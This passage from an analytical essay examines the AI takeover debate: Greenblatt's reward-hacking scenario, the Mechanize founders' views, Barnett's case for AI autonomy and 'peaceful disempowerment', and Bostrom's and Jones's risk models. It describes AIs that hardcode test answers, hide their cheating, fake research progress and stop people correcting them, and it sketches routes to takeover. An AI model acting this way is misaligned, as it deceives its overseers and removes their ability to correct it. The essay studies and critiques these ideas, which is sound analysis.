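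Greenblatt's scenario begins with AIs that are careless rather than malicious. They cheat on difficult tasks and present poor work as good. Developers catch and penalise some of the cheating but unknowingly reward the rest, so the AIs learn to conceal it for longer. The AIs may also develop a general desire for high scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often used one crude trick, writing the expected test answers directly into its code, but Greenblatt thinks later models pursue scores in more varied ways. AIs in charge of a company's research might eventually find it easier to fake progress and stop anyone from correcting them than to build a better model.

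Patel objected that punishing children usually teaches them to behave rather than to steal more cleverly. He added that developers can test an AI far more thoroughly than parents can test a child. Greenblatt replied that children have inborn social instincts and that AIs go through far more training. He accepted that penalties teach some honesty, and said the outcome depends on how much cheating still earns a reward.

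A simple calculation shows why difficult tasks are the most dangerous. Suppose an apparent success earns one point in training and a detected cheat loses one. Honest work succeeds with probability *h*, and the developer catches a share *d* of cheats. Cheating then earns more on average if

1 − 2*d* > *h*

If honest work completes a task 95 per cent of the time, the developer has to catch only 2.5 per cent of cheats to make honesty the better strategy. If honest work succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the developer has to catch 40 per cent. Greenblatt has likewise seen the worst behaviour when he pushed models to the limit of their abilities, and he expects automated research to consist of work at that limit.

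Patel also thought smaller disasters would come first and alarm people enough to make them stop. Greenblatt considered this plausible but worried that the United States and China might each keep going out of fear of the other, or that developers might suppress the visible incidents without removing their cause.

When Patel asked for the chance of an AI takeover by 2040, Greenblatt answered, "Maybe around 35 or 40%?" This spoken guess covered every route to takeover, and he thought that if one happened, the cause would quite likely be something they had not discussed. He could also imagine fast research helping, if the AIs that took it over were well aligned and made each new generation safer. He thought fairly ordinary precautions might be enough, and feared a problem that was "totally manageable but brutally mismanaged". Patel came away more worried about reward hacking but still unconvinced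 that takeover was likely.

The hopeful scenario requires AIs to be well aligned when they take over AI research. In the founders' slower transition, developers could misjudge a model's motives at that point and still have years to discover the mistake.

### Whether rivals would keep up

The founders expect many AIs to compete, with none strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise. Faster research could upset this balance even if several companies remained in the race. Suppose two companies are six months apart, and each starts advancing at five times the ordinary pace once its AIs can do the research. When the second company's AIs can do the research, the first company is two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress ahead. If both then advance equally fast, the gap stays that wide.

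Diminishing returns could slow the leading company and let the second catch up. Theft could also help a rival catch up, and Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an advanced AI researcher. But if the original AI were misaligned, an AI trained with the stolen recipe would be misaligned too.

Secrecy could widen the gap between the leading company and everyone else. Patel recalled that Anthropic's employees had Mythos in February 2026, about four months before the public did. If AI progress were five times faster than usual, the same delay would cover 20 months of progress at the ordinary pace, so governments and other companies might have little experience of the systems they were supposed to keep in check.

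AIs might also have a lot in common, even if there are many of them. Greenblatt described an investigation at Google DeepMind into why its models kept producing laments about their failures. The company traced the problem to data used early in training, and the behaviour persisted even after researchers removed every example that looked depressed. Greenblatt took this as evidence that hidden traits can pass from one generation of models to the next, and noted that different companies' models have partly shared origins.

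Erdil doubts that "all AI" would act as a group. But a takeover that began inside an AI company might need only the AIs training the next model, not the millions doing other jobs. The AIs doing the training could give that model goals they chose.

### What AIs would still need from the economy

Besiroglu argued that AIs would do better to use existing markets and supply chains than to build their own. This incentive would probably outlast the other protections, because a software-only explosion would produce better programs but no mines, power stations or chip factories. AIs that depended on people to run those would have good reason to keep the economy working, though not necessarily to leave people in charge of it.

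Greenblatt thinks AIs could escape this dependence without mastering every human job. They would need to be very good at designing chips, factories and robots, which could then build more of one another. Patel compared them to someone who arrived in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns and so had little need to win over Parliament. But factories take time to build, and a government could refuse them land or electricity. That gives people a chance to intervene, unless they have come to rely on the factories.

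The argument from trade is also weaker for an AI used only inside the laboratory. It has one employer and no customers, and faster research would replace it even sooner, so it would have even less reason to wait for the rewards of trade.

### The case that institutions will set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think people and organisations will slow AI's effects even if its abilities keep growing quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), all three call advanced AI transformative and take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously, but they reject the view that superintelligence would remove every obstacle to its use.

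Their essay sets out a position and announces a new research organisation to study these questions, but it does not measure how fast AI spreads. They favour many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and want resilience to become central. That could mean electricity grids that keep working after a cyberattack, or hospitals that can operate without AI. Such measures would be useful whether or not AI research sped up, because they do not depend on judging an AI's motives correctly.

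Slow institutions protect people best when AI has to go through them to be used. A hospital may take years to change how it treats patients, but an AI company can give its researchers a new model the day it is ready. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR reported no bottleneck that would clearly stop research from accelerating further, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about the economy even if research inside a few laboratories moves much faster.

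METR's evidence also leaves room to doubt a sudden explosion. Much of it comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex real-world work, as Lorica points out. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that AIs could already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that such researchers are not much help. He thought AIs still lacked good researchers' intuition about which experiments to run and which training methods would work.

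If AIs remain weaker at open-ended work, full automation of research may be further away than their progress on well-defined tasks suggests. But this delay is less reassuring about safety, because Greenblatt worries about AIs that excel at checkable work but lack the judgement to make their successors safe. When he had several AIs work on a research project, one would sometimes cheat and the others would continue working from its result. That is a serious weakness if developers rely on AIs to check other AIs.

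### What would distinguish the two pictures

Cotra reasons that AI must help researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice its old rate. If that help keeps growing while the pace of progress stays the same or slows, a shortage of computing power or good ideas is probably holding research back, as the founders would expect. If a later investigation found progress at three or four times the old rate without a matching increase in computing power, a feedback loop would be more likely. Such investigations will need better measures, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

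Where the best AI is used also matters. Under broad automation, customers should get models soon after employees do, and output should rise in many industries as the models improve. If AI research is automated first, companies' internal models would move far ahead of anything on sale, while most other workplaces would change little. Companies could publish the delay between internal use and release, along with the share of their computing power that goes to AI-run research.

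Evaluators could also test each new generation of models on open-ended work. If models became as good at this work as they are at checkable tasks, they might also be able to do the parts of safety research that are harder to check. If they improved only on tasks with clear answers, AI research could speed up while safety research fell behind.

The record of faults may be the most useful evidence. Since 2025 Greenblatt has expected misbehaviour to become rarer while the worst cases become more serious, although a recent increase in frequency surprised him. If the founders are right about repeated correction, serious cases should become rarer too, particularly on tasks at the limit of each new model's ability. Developers could also count the new models they train between the first sign of a serious fault and a working fix. If that number kept rising, repeated deployment would be failing even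 if each fix took no longer than before.

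## Whether peaceful loss of control is acceptable, and whether to speed it up

The two sides also disagree about which outcomes would be bad, so better evidence about how AI behaves and how fast it improves would not end the dispute. Most safety researchers take it for granted that humans should stay in control, but Barnett thinks people could rightly let AIs gain most of the power in the world, provided the change is peaceful. He also wants to speed up the technology that would make this change possible.

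### The moral case for AI autonomy

In December 2024, Barnett defended legal rights for AIs mainly as a way to keep humans safe. A month later, in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), he added that AIs might deserve such rights. He starts from the principle that it is wrong to discriminate against a sophisticated mind because of what it is made of. He notes that parents accept that a child will grow up, gain an adult's freedoms and perhaps become powerful. If an AI has the mental capacities that entitle people to freedom, he sees no good reason to deny it the same freedom because it runs on chips.

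A common reply is that children mostly grow up to want worthwhile things, whereas AIs might want only to collect paperclips or calculate digits of pi. Barnett expects advanced AIs to have preferences at least as varied and complex as people's. He also thinks they may well be conscious. Consciousness seems widespread among animals, which suggests to him that it is useful and could arise in machines that behave similarly. But his argument does not depend on AIs being conscious, because he leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters morally is whether beings get what they want. On that view, an AI with meaningful preferences matters morally even if it feels no pleasure or pain.

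In his April 2024 thread, Barnett argued that AIs trained on human writing would share many human social and moral concepts. He called it "largely arbitrary and baseless" to favour human values over theirs. He also pointed out that humans run factory farms, so AIs would not have to be morally perfect to match them.

Barnett offers a thought experiment in which parents can genetically engineer people to exist only to serve them. If one of these people developed a harmless wish to collect paperclips, the owners would call that person "misaligned" and could replace or brainwash them. Barnett thinks that most of us would be horrified by this, and that much work on AI alignment follows the same logic.

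The comparison works best when a developer deletes or rewrites the settled wishes of an existing AI. It is weaker for a new AI, because before training there is nobody whose wishes the developer could override. In practice the two cases overlap, since developers train a model in stages and keep adjusting it after release.

Barnett accepts that people should be cautious, because they have long experience of how children turn out but none with advanced AIs. He would therefore give AIs freedoms gradually and restrict those that behave dangerously. But he objects to treating an AI's different preferences as sufficient reason to control it.

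### What counts as peaceful

Barnett defines *peaceful disempowerment* as humans losing most of their relative wealth, status and decision-making power without major violence, while still living alongside AIs in a way that benefits both. His definition excludes futures in which AIs later turn hostile, subvert law and politics so completely that humans lose all their rights, steal humanity's wealth and leave people much poorer, or heat the atmosphere until nobody can survive. His historical model is the landowning aristocracy, which lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution although many individual aristocrats prospered.

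Barnett's definition of "peaceful" covers the eventual outcome as well as how power changes hands. If humans lawfully transferred power to AIs and the AIs ruined them fifty years later, the transfer would not count as peaceful, but nobody could have known that at the time. Because the definition excludes most of the ways disempowerment could go badly, it is easy to agree that peaceful disempowerment would be acceptable. It is harder to say how often a lawful transfer would stay peaceful.

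Lukas Finnveden, replying to Barnett, asked how independent AIs would become rich. Industrial workers and entrepreneurs overtook the aristocrats by earning money. AIs would find that difficult, because competition from new copies would push down their pay as well as human wages. Finnveden thought they would probably need gifts from people, or laws that raised their pay or gave them an income. If so, transferring wealth to AIs would be a political choice, and humans could decide which AIs received it.

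Erdil and Besiroglu are similarly tolerant of losing control, but for different reasons. Erdil told Patel that anyone who wants biological humans to make all the important decisions forever has reason to fear AI, but that he would be surprised if humans were still making those decisions in a million years even without AI. Besiroglu added that faster change among humans would also shift power, for example towards people who save more and take more risks. Patel objected that AI would change the direction of history as well as speed it up. Erdil said he had never seen a good argument for that.

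Erdil may well be right about the next million years, which makes permanent human control an unrealistic goal. But just as someone who expects to die eventually can still object to dying this year, expecting to lose control eventually doesn't make it acceptable to lose it within the lifetime of people now alive.

### The exchange with Kulveit

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay the Mechanize founders published in October 2025, argues that full automation is inevitable and good. That November, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit attacked it as an example of clever people finding reasons to see themselves as heroes while doing harm. He compared it with a 2023 comment in which Barnett described the most likely way for AI to go wrong.

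In that account, AIs gradually become more capable and take over human jobs. Their share of world output rises from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in one to ten years. Humans retire and cede real power to AIs while keeping their official titles. At first almost all the AIs are happy to work for people, although their values differ slightly from what people want. Then their values drift because of competition and cultural change, and at some point they decide to stop listening to people. Humans end up disempowered or extinct, perhaps within decades.

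Barnett had stressed that this could happen with nearly perfect alignment and no deception. He wrote that it would be "very bad" and that he was not sure what to do about it. He gave it less than a 50 per cent chance, mainly because people could use AI to foresee the danger and get its advice on avoiding it.

Kulveit thought the 2025 essay forecast much the same future that Barnett had once feared, but now presented it as good and inevitable. To Kulveit, Barnett also seemed to have forgotten his own reason for thinking that people could avoid that future. Another participant doubted that the founders were rationalising their business, because they had held similar views well before starting it.

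Barnett replied that some of his views had changed, but less than Kulveit thought. He quoted another of his 2023 comments, which said it would be good if AIs gained legal rights and people hired them to run society. He still largely agreed with the bleak account and called it his best guess about how AI could go wrong, but said he had explained "disempowerment" badly. He considers *violent disempowerment*, in which AIs seize power by force, morally bad. When humans willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes, he thinks the result will probably be good, or at least neutral. He thinks violent disempowerment is unlikely and doubts that pausing AI development would make it much less likely.

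The second comment from 2023 shows that Barnett drew this distinction before Mechanize existed, which weakens the charge that he invented it to justify the company. But the problem Kulveit found remains. In the 2023 account, people first hand over power voluntarily and lawfully to AIs that mean well, and disaster follows when the AIs' values change. If this is still Barnett's best guess about how things could go wrong, the future he hopes for and the one he fears start the same way. He needs a reason to expect that AIs would keep treating people well after people could no longer force them to.

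### Consent, consciousness and second thoughts

Other participants in the discussion with Kulveit asked how voluntary such a transfer would be. One objected to a future in which more than 90 per cent of people depended on welfare or charity and had no bargaining power. Another imagined AIs outcompeting humans fairly until the AIs owned everything, including all water rights. A third thought ordinary people had gained influence because firearms made mass armies worthwhile, and would lose it once AI weapons made those armies useless.

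All of these situations could arise legally, but people meaningfully consent to something only if they could refuse it without serious harm. If a parliament gives AIs permanent control of the electricity grid because no human still knows how to run it, the vote may be legal, but the members had little choice. Barnett's phrase "humans willingly transfer power" also leaves out disagreements among humans. A majority might agree while a minority objects, or rich countries might decide for poor ones, and no generation can consent on behalf of the next.

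His argument about consciousness is plausible but far from conclusive. Animals may need consciousness to perceive and plan because of how brains evolved, while machines might do the same things without it. Chess programs already plan many moves ahead, and few people think they feel anything. Anyone who believes only feelings matter would then see a future run by unfeeling AIs as having no value, however many preferences it satisfied.

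Barnett could answer that denying freedom to vast numbers of conscious AIs would also be a terrible mistake. That is true, and it is a reason not to automate quickly. Barnett compares the way people in the AI risk debate treat advanced AIs to slavery. If he is right about what such AIs deserve, automating the economy quickly under laws that treat AIs as property would create an enormous number of workers in that position. Patel similarly worries that trillions of digital beings could suffer at work. Erdil suggested training current AIs to value happiness and dislike suffering, and building society's ability to intervene later.

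Society can intervene later only if people still have the power to do so. In February 2024 a reader, Emre Kaplan, told Barnett that the changes AI brings would probably be irreversible, so it was worth taking more time to learn first. Barnett replied that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution. Another reader answered that caution might have been right at the time, even though things turned out well. Barnett's own plan for AI rights also depends on reversibility, because people must be able to withdraw a freedom that AIs misuse, and they can do that only while humans run the courts and police.

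### What a year's delay costs

Barnett's main reason for hurrying is that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs that save billions of lives. Erdil told Patel that each year of delay might mean the deaths of 100 million people alive today, or even 200 million. At $10 million a life, 100 million deaths come to $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Both numbers are high, since about 60 million people die each year and $10 million is at the top of the range that rich Western countries use. Besiroglu gave a lower estimate of tens of trillions of dollars a year, based on what consumers might give up to get automation sooner.

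A simple calculation in lives shows how much safety a delay would have to buy. Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, but might instead kill everyone. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by at least

60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

To be worthwhile, a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7 percentage points. If the risk were only 2 per cent, removing it completely would not justify waiting more than about three years. If it were 20 per cent and ten years of research could halve it, waiting would clearly be better. Barnett told Kulveit that even if a pause reduced the danger, the probability was low enough to accept. Whether that is a good reason not to pause depends on what he means by low and on how much risk each year of waiting would remove.

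This calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- *Partial cures.* AI will not prevent every death, and new treatments take time to test and distribute. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would only have to cut the risk by 0.07 points.
- *Future people.* Extinction would also prevent everyone who might live later from being born. Counting just 100 billion of them, with the same weight as people alive today, lowers the threshold from 0.7 points to less than 0.06.
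- *Other medical progress.* Doctors would go on finding treatments during a delay, and specialised AI might help them without taking over the whole economy.
- *Harm short of extinction.* People could survive but permanently lose control of their future, or live through a disaster that left them much worse off.
- *Whether waiting helps.* Erdil thinks that researchers who had paused in 2016, with the computers of that time, would have discovered none of the alignment methods that later proved useful. He and Besiroglu consider it unclear whether going faster makes disaster more or less likely.

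Most of these omissions favour waiting, but Erdil's point could outweigh them, because a delay that does not reduce the risk is not worth even one life. But his example is less persuasive when applied to a pause in late 2026, because researchers now have models that can deceive, cheat and break into computers, and could study those models without building stronger ones.

Barnett's case for speed also depends on his moral views. He has argued that extinction by AI differs from extinction by asteroid because AIs would replace humans, so the future would not be empty. Human extinction carries much less extra weight for someone who values those AIs as much as future humans, but anyone who values them less will find his case much weaker, even if they agree with him about every probability.

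### From one year to many

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a fuller version of the calculation. The philosopher compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years. With a risk *x* of immediate extinction, launching it would increase average life expectancy if

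(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

These limits assume a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom assumes instead that safety improves over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly. Discounting future years of life makes longer delays worthwhile. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to reach the necessary ability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

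Bostrom's timing model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It assumes that people's annual risk of dying stays constant until superintelligence arrives, and sets that risk at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, to match an average of 40 more years of life. But Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year. Most people's risk is low now and will rise as they age, so about a third as many people would die in the first years of waiting as a constant 2.5 per cent implies.

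A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems but will still encourage people to favour acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's moral standpoint as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström finds accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

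Barnett would accept far less risk than the 97 per cent limit allows. He wrote in April 2024 that he probably would not cure ageing if that raised the chance of human extinction by 40 percentage points. He gives great weight to people alive today, but he also has some sympathy with *longtermism*, the view that the distant future matters enormously. His support for acceleration therefore depends on the actual risk being low, which the arguments about alignment, correction and trade were meant to show.

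### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk a society should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) ≤ *g*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, *c*. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year with a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the expected loss is worth 12 per cent of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10 per cent gain, so people should turn it off at once. If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 6 per cent and they should carry on. But *v* rises as they get richer, because they have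 more to lose and need extra money less, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones represents the benefit of consuming *c* as

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where *ū* is a constant and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the second term. People should then use AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having taken a 4 per cent chance.

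The results differ so much because *u* has an upper limit when γ is above 1. *The AI Dilemma*, Tom Houlden's extension of the model, uses a scale where life today is worth 6, and even infinite wealth could not raise that value above 7 when γ is 2, or above 6.5 when γ is 3. Jones notes that poorer people gain more from extra consumption and would accept larger gambles than rich people. So far, a few companies in rich countries are taking the gamble for everyone.

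In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-time risk people take when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking, first if AI only raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, then if it also halves the death rate.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The 30 per cent growth that the Mechanize founders expect makes little difference to how much risk is acceptable. With γ at 2, it raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to about 6.3 per cent, and even infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1 per cent. Medical advances matter much more, because longer lives and a lower chance of extinction are the same kind of benefit. If Jones is right, the case for taking a large risk depends mostly on what AI might do for health, and much less on explosive growth.

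In this model, giving more weight to the future can make people either more or less cautious. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too. This result assumes that AI is the only way to get those longer lives, which is hard to believe over centuries.

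The model compares using AI with never using it, so it does not show when to start. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research reduces the risk. He also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, although many people consider extinction worse.

### Is the future already written?

In the founders' essay, Barnett and colleagues give a different reason for not holding back, arguing that people have very little choice about which technologies they develop. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. If someone will inevitably build AIs that replace workers, a company can decide only whether to help build them sooner.

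Their main evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the modern way to smelt aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Civilisations isolated from each other also developed many of the same things. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigated farms, street grids, taxes and professional armies.

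The founders accept that governments can restrict nuclear power, but say this is because coal, gas and hydroelectricity can replace it. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Human cloning is a harder case for their argument, since it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, while AI would do so quickly. They also expect workers with AI tools to lose out to full automation, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a company could send a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

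Luke Drago answers in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose which technologies to develop first. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to keep people economically useful, so he too has a business interest in the argument. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and the United States went to the Moon long before there would have been a market for it. He proposes putting more effort into AI that assists individuals, and into powerful but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

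Drago also calls the founders' theory unfalsifiable. If a country gives up a technology, the founders can say that it offered no decisive advantage, or that somebody will develop it eventually. He thinks their recruitment also undermines their claim, because nobody needs to hire engineers for something that will happen anyway. This objection is weak, since the founders say only that the outcome is inevitable, and they are hiring people to bring it about sooner.

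But their essay concedes that people can delay a technology, and delay is mainly what safety researchers want. One participant in the discussion with Kulveit said that passengers in a car that is certain to stop still care whether it brakes or hits a wall. Another said that delaying superintelligence for a generation, as people have done with cloning, could be very useful. Even if full automation is inevitable, the founders still have to show that reaching it sooner is better.

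The founders spend little of the essay on this. Its closing section promises cures that could greatly extend people's lives, an end to chronic pain and more joy than people can now imagine, but does not mention takeover or loss of control. *Water Above the Ocean*, which largely shares the founders' belief that technology shapes society, says the essay argues at length for inevitability but barely argues that the result will be good. Drago adds that people who could no longer live on their wages would depend on the goodwill of governments and the rich for access to these cures.

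### The beliefs behind the company

After listening to Erdil and Besiroglu on Patel's podcast in April 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz decided that he understood why they had founded Mechanize. In *You Better Mechanize*, he attributes several beliefs to them:

- AI that can match people at everything is still far away.
- The problems it will cause are fairly easy to solve, and faster development does not make them harder.
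- It is acceptable for AIs to end up controlling almost all resources and the future.
- People alive today matter more than people who might live later, partly because nobody can predict the distant effects of present actions.

Mowshowitz disagrees with much of this, but thinks anyone who held all these beliefs would have more than enough reason to start such a company. Someone who accepts only some of them could reach a very different conclusion. For example, a person might think alignment is easy and still refuse to let AIs control the future. Another might share Barnett's moral views but want ten more years of research to make sure the transfer is peaceful.

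The company's critics also disagreed about what it would accelerate. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers superintelligence dangerous, at first welcomed Mechanize as a move towards more specialised AI. Richard Ngo replied that it was one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. Mechanize wanted to train AIs to complete long tasks that lack clear criteria for success, coordinate with others and change their priorities when something went wrong. An AI would need the same skills for a wide range of office jobs, for AI research, or for carrying out a plan of its own.

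Mowshowitz grants that speeding up practical automation could make sense if superintelligence is far enough away, because people would get useful services without greatly hastening the danger. If superintelligence is near, the same work leaves less time to prepare. The founders were therefore relying on their long timelines when they judged their company harmless. We can test those timelines against events much sooner than we can test views about what humans and AIs deserve.
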